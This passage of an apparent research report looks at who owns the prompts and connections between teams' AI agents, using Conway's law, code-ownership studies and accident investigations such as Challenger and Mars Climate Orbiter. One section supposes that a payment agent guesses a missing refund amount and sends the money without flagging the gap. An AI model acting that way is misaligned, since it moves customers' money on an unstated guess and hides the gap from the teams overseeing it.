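| Operating system | Linux | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux (another version) | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
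| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

In all five product types, the close-knit team's product had the higher cost, at 2.3 to 6.1 times that of the open-source product. If organisation made no difference, the open-source product would have the lower cost in all five only about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

Gnumeric's propagation cost was about twice that of any other open-source product in the sample, so the researchers checked how its developers worked. One person had made almost 40% of the changes, and four people had made about 70%. In the Apache web server, an open-source project with a propagation cost below 1%, the most active developer made less than 7% of the changes. Although Gnumeric was open source, its development resembled that of a small team. This fits the hypothesis, but the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the odd result.

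The sample is small. Commercial source code was hard to get, so for some products the researchers used the first public release of code that had started out in a company. They counted Berkeley DB as a close-knit team's product despite its open-source licence, because a handful of people developed it. They matched products by size but didn't test whether the matched products did exactly the same things. They also couldn't tell whether developers on open projects create fewer connections because they rarely talk or because project leaders choose a modular design so that volunteers can contribute.

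For the question of ownership, a bigger limitation is that the study compared whole organisations. The results make it plausible that communication affects design, but they don't show what happens to one interface when two particular teams stop talking. An observation from the researchers' work with companies is more relevant. Managers almost always believed their designs were highly modular, but the boxes they drew on whiteboards rarely matched the connections in the code, and a manager can't assign an owner to a connection that isn't on the diagram.

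### What 142 studies found

*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether ties between people (communication, a shared workplace or a shared employer) match the dependencies between the parts they work on. Fifty of the studies described companies or industries without judging their performance. Of these, 35 found a strong match, 11 a partial match and four no match. Sixteen of the 50 looked inside individual firms, which makes them the closest to the refund shop. Of those, 12 found a strong match, three a partial match and one no match.

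By contrast, ten of the 18 descriptive studies (56%) of open collaborative projects, most of them in software, failed to support the hypothesis. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools let people coordinate through the work itself. A contributor can read the current code, change it, see what happens and undo the change if it does damage, all without speaking to the other developers. A company could hope to coordinate this way by keeping every prompt where all its teams can read it. This would probably work less well for prompts than for code, because contributors need to understand what they are changing and see the result quickly.

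Matching the organisation to the product isn't always good for the company. In 64 studies that considered performance, organisations that mirrored their products did well in 21 cases and badly in six. In five of those six, people organised around the current design failed to notice an innovation that cut across it, which Colfer and Baldwin call a mirroring "trap". All 20 cases of partial mirroring, where people knew more about neighbouring parts than their own tasks required, turned out well. Colfer and Baldwin caution that researchers often choose successful firms to study, so companies that tried partial mirroring and failed may be missing.

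Their review also covers ten cases of "premature modularization", in which companies split up the work before they understood how the parts depended on one another. In a separate case, Chrysler gave a supplier a written specification for the Jeep Cherokee's windscreen wipers. The supplier misunderstood some of it, the design failed, and the two companies started again with daily phone calls and meetings in person. They had a written interface from the start, but neither company had made sure that both understood it in the same way.

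A company that gives each team its own agent takes a similar risk by assuming that it already knows what the agents need from one another and that a message format covers it. The shop's format has a field for the amount, but none for whether the amount includes shipping. Colfer and Baldwin would call the missing fact a latent dependency, and it has no owner because nobody has noticed it.

### The cost of missing conversations

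In *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination*, Herbsleb (2016) recalls research at the telephone equipment maker Lucent, where a change took about 2.5 times as long when people at more than one site worked on it. Work across sites involved more people, and the number of people strongly predicted the delay. Neither the size of the change nor distance by itself explained the difference. Herbsleb suggests that requests may have gone first to the wrong person, or to someone who could do only part of the job. Interviews showed that developers often didn't know who was responsible for what at the other site.

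Lucent also had an arrangement that resembles a platform team surrounded by product teams. A central site maintained the core software, and centres near important customers adapted it. The core had a clear owner, but people at the centres had trouble getting their questions answered and felt that the core developers made changes with little regard for the effect on customised versions.

Cataldo and Herbsleb later measured the gap directly in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*. They use the term socio-technical congruence for how closely people's actual coordination matches the coordination their work requires. A simple version is the share of necessary conversations that take place. In the refund shop, the platform team needs to talk to each of the other four teams, and compliance needs to talk to payments about the shipping fee. If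 only the platform team's four conversations happen, congruence is 80%, and customers lose money because compliance and payments didn't discuss the fee.

The researchers studied two projects with different levels of experience. A young company with 114 developers in eight teams was building a data storage system, and its records covered 8,257 completed change requests over 39 months. An established supplier to the car industry had 380 developers in 37 teams across Europe and India, and its records covered 4,170 completed requests over 65 months. They reconstructed who had worked with whom from sources such as comments on change requests and, at the storage company, stored chat messages.

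In both projects, larger gaps between required and actual coordination were associated with more software failures, and a closer match between the two was associated with faster development. The study is observational, so it can't rule out that some other feature of difficult work caused both the poor coordination and the failures. But the pattern appeared in two very different companies, which makes a coincidence less likely.

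Each company had made one team responsible for each component of its system, but 2,340 of the car supplier's change requests (56%) still involved more than one team and so depended on cooperation between them.

Cataldo and Herbsleb had earlier found that direct references in the code, such as one file calling another, were a relatively poor guide to which developers needed to talk to each other. Logical dependencies, identified by finding files that are repeatedly changed together, were a better guide. This difference probably matters even more for prompts. The policy agent's prompt and the payment agent's prompt may both depend on the same refund rule without either mentioning the other, so a tool that traces calls would find no connection.

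### When a model fills in what the teams didn't agree

Conway assumed that two parts can't work together unless their designers have agreed how. With ordinary code, a missing agreement often causes a visible failure. If a request to the payment service lacks the required amount, the service rejects it and logs an error, and an engineer has to ask the compliance team what went wrong. That conversation may also settle who looks after the interface.

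A language model may carry on instead of stopping when a message is incomplete. Suppose the policy agent writes "approved, minus shipping" and gives no figure. The payment agent could look up the order, guess which shipping charge the message refers to, and send the money. If such guesses are usually right, neither team learns that they never agreed on what the message should contain, and nobody sees a reason to appoint an owner for the connection.

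This is an inference that the research on mirroring can't confirm, because Colfer and Baldwin's sample ends in 2015. Some evidence suggests that models can bridge such gaps. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that receive the identifier of a piece of cloud infrastructure and have to find the people responsible for it. An agent that sees the name "payments-api-prod-alb" infers that the item belongs to the live version of a payments service, then searches tickets and code for that service. Nobody had to write down the connection beforehand. The agents were usually right, which is useful in an investigation but would also make a missing agreement hard to notice in a refund system.

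Agents also weaken Conway's premise that designers must negotiate. A team can connect its orchestrator to another team's agent by reading the tool description, without speaking to anyone, so the agent's owners may not know the connection exists. Liu and colleagues argue that a hidden or ambiguous handoff between groups in a company can become a hidden or ambiguous dependency in its agents, but they haven't tested this.

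Other evidence suggests that the contrast with ordinary code is smaller than it first appears. The shop's glue script contains no language model, yet it keeps subtracting the shipping fee after the policy agent has changed, without raising an error. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues warned of similar silent damage in machine-learning systems. Developers can also make agents fail visibly. Gilat and colleagues' program sends a conclusion back for another round if it isn't based on evidence the agent has seen. A schema that rejects any refund without an amount would do much the same for the shop. But someone has to decide that the check is worth having, and nobody has that job when the connection has no owner.

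### How an owner disappears

A connection may also start with an owner and lose it later. Ahlgren and colleagues' account of ownership records at Facebook suggests how much work it takes to keep such records accurate. The company distinguished a few hundred types of software item and had many millions of files and millions of data tables. Around 100,000 files changed each day in one of its larger code repositories. Among roughly 100,000 scheduled data jobs, Ahlgren and colleagues counted about 10,000 changes of owner in four months. That figure partly reflects a drive to improve the records, so it doesn't measure how quickly they go out of date on their own.

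Facebook called an item unowned only if it had no owner at all, which its escalation rules usually prevented. The company was more concerned with whether the recorded owner was still the most suitable one, so it built Ownesty, a system that recommends owners. Ownesty collects traces of who has worked with an item, such as administrative actions in a database log, and learns from which proposed owners people accepted or rejected in the past. It can often narrow the choice to between three and 100 candidates before ranking them. The developers favoured simple models so that people could see the reasons for a recommendation before accepting it, rejecting it or passing it on.

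Ahlgren and colleagues give no accuracy figures, but they describe cases that no ranking can solve. The most suitable people may have just left the team or the company. Several candidates may also be about equally suitable, which makes a recommendation hard to act on. A script between two agents is likely to have both problems, because each team knows only half of it, and the person who knew all of it, often the one who wrote it, may have left.

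Reorganisations can do similar damage without anyone leaving. If the shop merged its messaging team into support, the old team's name could remain beside the notification agent's tool description for months. The team's new manager might not know that the description was the team's job.

The problem is worse because the layers of an agent system change at different speeds. Liu and colleagues estimate that an agent's business behaviour typically changes within hours to weeks, the software that governs its runs within days to months, and the infrastructure within weeks to years. A connection between two layers can go out of date whenever either one changes. An infrastructure team that reviews its settings once a year would be poorly suited to maintaining a prompt that the business rewrites every week.

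Prototypes that become products lose their owners more gradually. MacCormack and colleagues point out that software rarely dies, because each version becomes the base for the next. The first release of Linux in 1991 had only 45 components, and twenty years later people other than its creator, Linus Torvalds, had written 95% of the code. A large community maintains Linux, but a company's prototype may have only the engineer who built it, who may have thought the connections were temporary.

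Successors may then keep a system running without understanding it. Verraes (2022), in *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs*, recalls a software company whose engineers had inherited most of their design from predecessors. They understood it so poorly that they erased and rebuilt the customer dashboard's database every night to keep its results reasonably consistent. They could respond to the symptoms but couldn't safely approve a change to the underlying design. This is one consultant's anecdote, and it doesn't show how often the same thing happens with agents.

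### Finding owners from the records they leave

Gilat and colleagues' study, from November 2026, shows how much knowledge about who is responsible for what can remain outside official records. The researchers, who work for the security company Sola Security, examined 100 items in one organisation's Amazon cloud account, such as databases, load balancers and stored secrets. The organisation had 59,309 items of types that a person or team could own and 73 people in its staff directory, or about 800 items per person. It used none of the standard tags for recording an owner or team.

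The researchers compared two ways of finding the people connected with each item. The first was a general-purpose coding agent, which received the item's identifier and access to the live systems but no guidance about ownership or the organisation. The second was their own system, which also used agents but had first analysed how the organisation's names, tickets, code and staff accounts relate. A language model then checked the evidence for every person either method proposed, and the researchers pooled the confirmed answers.

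| Confirmed connection between a person and an item | Total in the pool | Found by the specialised system | Found by the general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: named on the item, or recorded as its creator | 49 | 47 | 48 |
| Direct work: builds, changes, runs or answers for it | 141 | 131 | 53 |
| Weaker connection | 40 | 20 | 29 |
| All | 230 | 198 | 130 |

Both methods found almost everyone who was named on an item, but the specialised system found more of the people who had worked on an item without being named there. For items with no explicit owner, it found 117 of 123 such people, while the general-purpose agent found 47. Code history supported 46% of the specialised system's confirmed answers and 2% of the general-purpose agent's.

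Some of the wrong answers show ownership decay. The checks rejected 12 of the specialised system's proposals and 10 of the general-purpose agent's, eight of each because the person had left or didn't appear in the organisation's directories.

These figures come from one organisation and from a company with a product in this field. They don't include people both methods missed, so the true coverage may be lower. Because the organisation had no central database of declared owners, the study can't show whether deriving owners from activity works better than asking teams to keep a register up to date.

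As with edit histories, the people the system finds aren't necessarily owners in the full sense. If the shop ran this search on its glue script, it would probably find the departed contractor and a few editors from compliance and payments. They would be useful people to invite to a meeting, but someone would still have to choose one as the owner and get their agreement.

### Reorganised companies and single teams

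Verraes argues that even if communication shapes systems, rearranging the teams can repair a new or flexible design but not a rigid one. One of his clients had built its product around a set of form and rule tools so that engineers could avoid learning a complicated field of regulation. Years later, anything the tools couldn't handle needed engineers, budgets and a lot of negotiation between groups. The design had originally followed from the way the company worked, but by then rearranging the teams couldn't undo it. Conway told Verraes that he saw the relationship between communication and design as a constraint "and no more".

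Prompts can become as hard to change as such a product, even though anyone can retype a sentence, when teams have added so many local instructions that nobody dares to remove one. Giving the shop's orchestration prompt to a new team wouldn't make it clear which lines still matter, but it would give someone the authority to find out, and the company wouldn't have to redesign anything.

The explanation based on separate teams also doesn't apply to a product whose agents all come from one small team. In Conway's diagram of the organisation, all the parts merge into a single dot, so there are no lines between groups to neglect. Colfer and Baldwin add that people can understand a simple system without organising themselves to match it. A start-up with three engineers and four agents may have no ownership problem.

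Having one team build all the agents could cause difficulties later. In MacCormack and colleagues' comparison, the close-knit teams produced the most entangled software, possibly because developers who can ask each other questions don't need clean boundaries. If one team had built all of the refund shop's agents, two colleagues could have settled the shipping fee by talking. If the company later split that team into compliance and payments, both new teams would depend on an unwritten agreement that neither of them made.

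## Does clear ownership make software more reliable?

Conway's law may help explain why some connections have no owner, but it doesn't show that a missing owner leads to failures. Researchers have tested a similar idea on ordinary code since at least 2008, mostly by comparing who edits each part of a program with how many bugs it has. In these studies, ownership nearly always means a share of the edits, so the results reflect who knows the code more than who approves changes or is responsible for them.

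### Who edited Windows

*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) studied the binaries of Windows Vista and Windows 7. A binary is a compiled file, such as a program or a driver, and may combine hundreds of source files. For each binary, the researchers calculated the top contributor's share of the changes and counted the minor contributors, who had each made less than 5% of the changes.

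The same calculation works for a prompt. Suppose the refund shop has a routing prompt that the orchestrator uses to choose which agent receives a case next. Nine people have changed it 40 times, making 14, 10, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 changes. The top contributor's share is 14/40 = 35%. The four people with one change each have a share of 1/40 = 2.5%, so they are minor contributors. The person with two changes is exactly at the 5% threshold.

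In Windows, binaries with more minor contributors had more failures before and after release, and binaries with a larger top share had fewer. Suomi, Ihantola and colleagues (2025) note in *A Mosaic of Perspectives*, a short review of ownership research, that the link with the top share was weaker. The link with minor contributors remained when Bird and colleagues accounted for a binary's size, complexity and amount of changed code. Moving the threshold for a minor contributor anywhere between 2% and 10% gave similar results. The routing prompt's low top share and four occasional editors would be a mild warning sign in a Windows component, but the Windows data don't show what is normal for a prompt.

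An earlier Microsoft study, *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008), used the company's organisation chart and edit records to calculate eight measures for each of Vista's 3,404 binaries. Three were counts: engineers still at Microsoft who had changed the binary, engineers who had changed it and since left, and edits. The other five described how the work was spread across the organisation. One, for example, was based on the position of the lowest person in the hierarchy whose staff had made more than 75% of the edits. The researchers expected better quality when that person was further down, because fewer people would then share control.

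They fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. The model predicted which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release. The table compares it with models based on more traditional measures. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

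| Basis of the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between components | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code that tests exercise | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational model did best on both counts, but it measures more than ownership. One of its eight measures is the number of edits, which the model based on code changes also uses. Nagappan and colleagues report only the combined accuracy of the eight, so it isn't clear how much of it came from knowing who was in charge.

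### Mixed results elsewhere

A group that included some of the same researchers compared Windows Vista with the programming tool Eclipse and the web browser Firefox in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010). They found a link between ownership and failures in all three, but its strength varied with how each project was developed.

Foucault, Falleri and Blanc repeated the Windows analysis on seven open-source Java projects in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* and were more sceptical. They studied single files and packages (groups of related files), counting edits either since the last release or over the project's whole history. The link between minor contributors and bugs was strongest for packages over the whole history. There, the correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.73 and passed 0.5 in three of the seven projects, on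 a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two rankings match perfectly.

Large packages tend to have both more contributors and more bugs. When the researchers adjusted for size, the correlations fell to between −0.05 and 0.41. They concluded that the Windows finding doesn't generalise to open-source software. But five of the seven adjusted correlations were still statistically significant, so there may still be a modest link. The results also depended on the period. In one project, Equinox, packages with a larger top share had more bugs when the researchers counted edits since the last release, but fewer when they counted the whole history.

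The links were even weaker for single files, partly because most files had no minor contributors and no bugs. In *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) criticised Foucault and colleagues for applying the 5% threshold to files, which have far fewer contributors than Windows binaries. A file needs at least 21 changes before one change is less than 5% of the total. In their own study of Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows, they raised the threshold to 50%. At that threshold, all nine editors of the routing prompt would be minor contributors.

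Greiler and colleagues confirmed the link between ownership and bugs in all four products. Their model used ownership measures to pick out files with at least one bug. About three-quarters of the files it flagged had bugs (median precision 0.74), but it missed most of the buggy files (median recall 0.38). It did better on whole directories, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.60.

The most recent replication, *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024), studied nine projects at Brightsquid, a much smaller company that makes secure messaging software for doctors and dentists. For individual files, the number of minor contributors had an average correlation of only 0.17 with bugs. The top contributor's share had a much stronger correlation of −0.63, so files with a dominant contributor tended to have fewer bugs. Ownership measures for whole directories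 showed almost no consistent link with bugs.

Koana and colleagues attribute the weak result for minor contributors to how Brightsquid works. The company gives each request to a developer who knows the customer, so many files have occasional editors by design. Another possible reason is that hardly anyone can fall below 5% in files with few changes, and one of the nine projects had only 12 commits (saved sets of changes) in total. A shortage of minor contributors would also explain why the number of *major* contributors had a correlation of 0.68 with bugs, contrary to the earlier studies. If nearly everyone is a major contributor, counting major contributors is much the same as counting all contributors, which gave a correlation of 0.69.

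When the researchers accounted for file size, complexity and the amount of code changed, minor contributors mattered more. Adding them to the model raised the share of bug variation it explained from 58% to 66% on average, but more than half of that gain came from a single project with two developers.

At least one study suggests the opposite. Rahman and Devanbu (2011), in *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, looked at who had written individual lines. According to Suomi and colleagues' summary, faulty code was more likely to be the work of a single developer, and experience with the file protected against bugs better than general experience did. The second finding fits the Windows studies if minor contributors cause problems because they don't know the code well. The first is consistent with a sole author making mistakes that nobody else notices.

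### What the edit counts leave out

Counting edits gives every change the same weight. One of the four people who changed the routing prompt only once may have written most of its text, while the person with 14 changes may have been correcting typos. *Code Ownership* (Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2024) compared counts of commits with counts of lines in 25 releases of seven open-source projects. In a typical file, the two methods had between 0% and 40% of the developers in common, depending on the project.

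One reason is that many files don't change between releases, so counting recent commits identifies no owner for them, even though somebody wrote every line. The researchers recommend counting lines to establish accountability and counting commits to plan quality improvements, because commits were more strongly linked to defects.

Both methods overlook reviewers. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) studied six releases of two large systems, Qt and OpenStack. Between 67% and 86% of the developers had written no changes for a given module but had helped review them. Modules were more likely to have defects after release when a larger proportion of their reviewers lacked expertise. If the shop's compliance officer reviews every change to the routing prompt but never edits it, their share of the edits is 0%, even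 though the prompt may depend on those reviews.

The biggest omission from these measures, as with the edit histories of instruction files, is who must answer for the prompt. Two versions of the shop could have identical edit histories. In one, the head of the platform team approves all 40 changes, rereads the prompt every month and has to explain any misrouted refunds. In the other, anyone can save a change, and each of the nine editors assumes that another is checking the whole prompt. Both prompts have a top share of 35% and four minor contributors, but only the first has an owner. If the person with 14 changes left the company, the top share would stay at 35%, though Nagappan and colleagues' count of departed engineers would rise.

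### Teams that own code other people write

The official owner of a component may do little of the work on it. Zabardast, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues studied this at a company that makes accounting software (*Exploring the Relationship Between Ownership and Contribution Alignment and Code Technical Debt*, 2023). The company recorded which team owned each component, so the researchers didn't have to guess the owner from who had edited it.

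The researchers followed ten components for three years. Each week, they averaged the owning team's share of commits, changed code, pull requests and tickets. They compared this average with technical debt, measured as a tool's estimate of the time needed to fix the problems in the code, divided by the number of lines. This measures untidy or risky code and may not match the number of failures.

In early 2021, the company split the team that owned these components in two and divided the components between the new teams. Some of the people who knew a component best ended up in the team that didn't own it. For one component, the owning team's average contribution fell from 84% to 35%.

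Before the split, a higher contribution from the owning team was associated with less technical debt in four of the eight components with enough data. Afterwards, this was true of three out of ten, and in five the relationship was reversed. Zabardast and colleagues report that debt tended to rise when the owning team did less than 40% of the work. They suggest that such a team may not know the code well enough to maintain it, or may suffer from diffusion of responsibility, where each person expects somebody else to deal with a problem. They also say that new features or the departure of senior staff could account for some of the increases. The researchers had predicted that code would decay faster when its owners contributed little, but they chose the 40% level only after inspecting the results. The study therefore supports investigating the problem more strongly than it supports the claim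 that a team needs to write 40% of the code it owns.

The routing prompt could easily be in this position. Suppose its official owner is the platform team, made up of the two people who made six and two changes. Together they made 8 of the 40 edits, or 20%. The shop's ownership register would look complete, but people on other teams would know most of the prompt's recent history.

### Do extra editors cause the failures?

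None of these studies assigned owners at random, so components with many editors might fail more often for other reasons. For example, a difficult or central component needs more changes, and more people work on it. The Windows study controlled for size and complexity, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but a component can be difficult in ways those measures don't capture, such as when its requirements keep changing.

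A file may also have many contributors because it is buggy, since every fix is an edit, often by someone who hadn't worked on the file before. Greiler and colleagues guarded against this by leaving bug fixes out of their ownership measures. They got very similar results when they put the fixes back in, which suggests the effect is small, at least at Microsoft.

Another possible explanation is the dependencies between components. According to Suomi and colleagues, Bird's team found that a minor contributor to one Windows component was often a major contributor to another component linked to it by a dependency. These people needed a change on the other side of the connection. In the shop, a payments engineer might edit the routing prompt once so that partial refunds reach the payment agent correctly. Her edit would raise the number of minor contributors, but it would also be a sign that the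 prompt connects two teams' work. If the prompt later fails, the cause may be the dependency rather than her unfamiliarity with the prompt.

*Putting it All Together*, another study of Vista and Eclipse, supports the view that both matter. It combined a network of dependencies between components with a network of who had worked on them, and predicted failures with precision and recall as high as 85%. Its predictions were at least as accurate as those of the earlier methods it was compared with.

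If dependencies are the main cause, banning occasional editors would do little good. The payments team would still need its change and would have to ask someone who knows less about payments to make it. According to later researchers, Bird and colleagues instead recommended that minor contributors discuss their changes with someone who knows the component, and that reviewers look at those changes more carefully.

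### When everyone owns the code

Some software teams reject individual owners on principle. Under collective code ownership, every developer has a duty to change any file that needs it. Supporters argue that this avoids bottlenecks, spreads knowledge and protects the team when someone leaves.

*U Owns the Code That Changes* (Borg, Tornhill and Mones, 2023) summarises interviews and observations at the software company Pivotal, where developers felt that shared ownership of code improved its quality and their understanding of the system. The feeling of shared ownership was important, and managers couldn't simply decree it. Suomi and colleagues add that this feeling was stronger when developers understood the context and had contributed to the code, and that larger teams and pressure to deliver put it at risk. This evidence comes from developers' impressions, not from counts of failures.

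Borg and colleagues also looked for collective ownership in 40 private code repositories from 18 companies and found it less common than its popularity as an ideal suggests. Most changes to a file came from people who had made either less than a tenth or more than nine-tenths of its previous changes. When people with less than a tenth worked on low-quality code, small changes took 45% longer and large ones 93% longer. All three researchers work for CodeScene, the company whose tool measured the quality of the code.

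A team that shares its code owns it collectively if the team reviews every change and answers for failures as a group, even if no individual made more than 10% of the edits. The findings on reviewers in Qt and OpenStack suggest that this can work when the reviewers know the code. It seems harder to apply to the routing prompt, whose nine editors may come from five teams with different managers. The editors have the shared access that collective ownership requires, but no group has accepted responsibility for the prompt.

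### What may carry over to prompts

The most plausible lesson for prompts is that experience with the particular prompt matters. Someone who has seen the routing prompt fail probably knows which odd-looking sentence is there for a reason, which is even harder to work out from a prompt than from code. This would favour having at least one person who knows the prompt well review every change, whoever writes it.

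The number of contributors could also serve as an easily measured warning sign, though only for some prompts. Vista binaries that dated from earlier versions of Windows had an average of 31 engineers working on them, so there was plenty of variation to measure. An orchestration prompt that five teams can edit is somewhat similar to those binaries. Most agent instruction files in public projects have a single author, so nearly all would get the same score, and the measure would be as uninformative as it was for small Java files.

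Failures are harder to count for prompts than for code. In the code studies, researchers usually assigned a bug to whichever file the developers changed to fix it. When the shop's agents misroute a refund, developers might fix the problem by adding a sentence to the routing prompt, making the message format stricter or switching models, so a count based on fixes could easily assign the failure to the wrong part.

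Brightsquid's chief technology officer concluded from his company's results that carefully maintained tests and interface agreements would predict defects better than anyone's share of the edits, and that developers should own those tests and agreements. A study of test suites at Microsoft, cited in Koana and colleagues' review, offers some support. The suites were less effective when their owners were spread across distant parts of the organisation. For the shop, this would mean making someone responsible for a set of sample cases that must reach the right agent after every change to the prompt.

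The same review covers 79 papers on software ownership published between 2005 and 2022. They examine ownership of nine kinds of things, including code, tests, bugs and requirements, but not prompts. The later studies by Borg, Zabardast, Thongtanunam and their colleagues are also about code. None of this research has directly tested whether prompts with clear owners fail less often, so for now that claim rests on an analogy with code.

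## What do accident investigations show about gaps between teams?

Accident investigators examine a single failure, interview the people involved and work out who was supposed to check what. Their reports are far more detailed than studies of code ownership, which cover thousands of files but reveal little about what people knew before something failed. Several of the reports describe problems where two teams' work met. But investigators study systems that failed, so they can't show how many neglected connections never do any harm.

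### Challenger: reviewers without their own information

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because rubber seals called O-rings failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen erosion on these seals after earlier flights, but NASA had kept flying the shuttle.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster suspecting misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found in the archives that NASA had a clear decision-making structure and consistently followed it. Vaughan's *System Effects* uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure, and its dependence on other people's information, can hide how serious a problem is from those who oversee the work, even when nobody conceals anything. People throughout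 NASA knew about the O-ring erosion but had come to see it as an acceptable risk.

Before each launch, a formal review examined the risks at four levels. The upper levels depended on the project groups for engineering data and analysis. When a group judged the seal erosion acceptable, its conclusion went up the hierarchy and later assessments relied on it. NASA's safety staff couldn't run their own tests to challenge it. After a flight with damaged seals, the next sometimes returned with less damage or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem.

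Critics of Vaughan's account point out that the engineers who knew the seals best argued the night before the launch against going ahead, and that managers who put safety first would have listened. Structural secrecy explains the years of accepted seal erosion better than it explains the final decision to launch.

A presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office, but each space centre's safety organisation still reported to that centre's director. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam struck it. Foam strikes were another problem that engineers had learned to accept. The investigators found few differences between the organisational causes of the two accidents. Vaughan worked on their staff, so their conclusion isn't independent support for her theory.

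Structural secrecy could affect the refund shop even if it appointed an approver for every prompt. If the approver of the orchestration prompt sees only test results supplied by whoever wrote the change, a second approver who reads the same results would add little protection.

### The Black Hawks: rules that people stopped following

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The aircraft belonged to the same operation, which protected the region's Kurds and enforced a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft. An Air Force radar plane, an AWACS, was controlling traffic and watching for threats. Its crew knew the helicopters had entered the zone. The fighter pilots didn't know, and they twice reported unknown radar contacts without receiving a warning.

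Snook's *Friendly Fire* attributes the accident partly to "practical drift", in which people's actions slowly depart from written procedures. Each unit adjusts the rules to suit its daily work. These adjustments may do no harm until another unit relies on the original rule.

GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, gives several examples. The written rules barred aircraft from entering the zone before fighters had searched it, but the helicopters were already inside. Pilots also had to report unknown aircraft to an officer on the AWACS who could stop an attack. The F-15 pilots didn't do so, and a representative of the Air Force's accident board told GAO that this contact "may not have been common practice". The commander of the operation's air forces testified that the officer had no authority over such encounters, which contradicted the written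 order.

Drift doesn't explain everything the pilots did. About a week earlier, the director of air operations had reminded pilots to report to that officer, after F-15 pilots initially ignored an instruction to break off an approach to an Iraqi aircraft. Officials also told GAO about poor discipline among F-15 pilots and an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots. Drift better explains the actions of the AWACS crew, who didn't routinely track the helicopters or tell other aircraft about them.

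Something similar could happen with a prompt. Suppose the refund shop's orchestration prompt sends every case to the policy agent, but support staff begin approving small refunds themselves to save time. The payments team then reads the prompt, concludes that the policy agent has already checked every refund, and removes its own check.

### Leveson: two controllers and a gap between them

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, analyses the same accident in *Engineering a Safer World*, covering the pilots, the AWACS crew and the higher levels of command. She treats safety as a problem of control, where the controller may be a person or a program. A controller needs a goal, a way to influence the system it controls, an accurate model of that system, and a way to observe the system's actual state.

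Leveson describes two situations in which controllers can fail to coordinate. At a boundary, each controller is responsible for one side and may assume the other is handling whatever lies between them. In an overlap, two controllers influence the same thing, so they may give conflicting commands or each may leave a task to the other.

The AWACS crew divided its work by area. One controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the no-fly zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. The accident board found that the controllers didn't clearly understand their individual responsibilities towards the helicopters. Leveson adds that the officer in charge of surveillance thought she had to identify aircraft only south of the zone's border, while the controller for the zone believed she was also identifying aircraft inside it.

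The psychologist Jacques Leplat studied a simpler case at a steel plant. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each expected the other to repair it. In Leplat's research on the steel industry, 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where work overlapped, although these areas made up a small part of the total. They may also have contained more dangerous work, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of unclear responsibility.

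Leveson's four requirements are also a useful test for an owner. In the refund shop, the compliance team has a goal, which is correct refunds, and a means of control, because it can edit the script that subtracts the shipping fee. But it may not know about the subtraction, and it doesn't see what customers receive. Naming the team as the script's owner wouldn't change either of these.

### Mars Climate Orbiter: a number in the wrong unit

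NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, as it arrived at Mars. The contractor Lockheed Martin had built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA centre in California, managed the mission and handled navigation. The mistake was in a data file that passed between the two organisations, as Conway's argument would suggest. Each time the spacecraft's small thrusters fired, ground software calculated the push and wrote it to the file, which JPL's navigators used to estimate the spacecraft's course.

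According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a written specification required the file to use newton-seconds, but the software wrote it in pound-force seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software, which read the values as newton-seconds, counted only about 22% of the actual push.

Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. One reason was that engineers had dropped a planned daily flip of the spacecraft, which would have reduced the need for firings, without telling the navigators. The team had aimed for a first closest approach of 226 km above Mars. A corrected calculation after the loss put the actual approach at 57 km, well below the 80 km minimum that the spacecraft could survive.

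The table lists the main chances to catch the mistake. The first row is based on a later safety message from NASA (2009), and the others on the board's findings.

| Possible check | Who could have made it | Why it didn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the file with the specification | Programmers and testers | Neither group used the specification properly |
| Test the whole chain, from thruster data to navigation | Developers, testers and navigators | The board found no sign of a complete test, and the navigators joined shortly before launch |
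| Compare the file with the spacecraft's own calculations, which used metric units | Navigators | They didn't know until long after launch that the spacecraft sent this data |
| Investigate the odd results that appeared in April 1999 | Navigators and spacecraft engineers | They relied on email and didn't use the formal system for reporting problems |
| Raise the spacecraft's course just before arrival | Operations team | Staff discussed it but hadn't prepared the manoeuvre |

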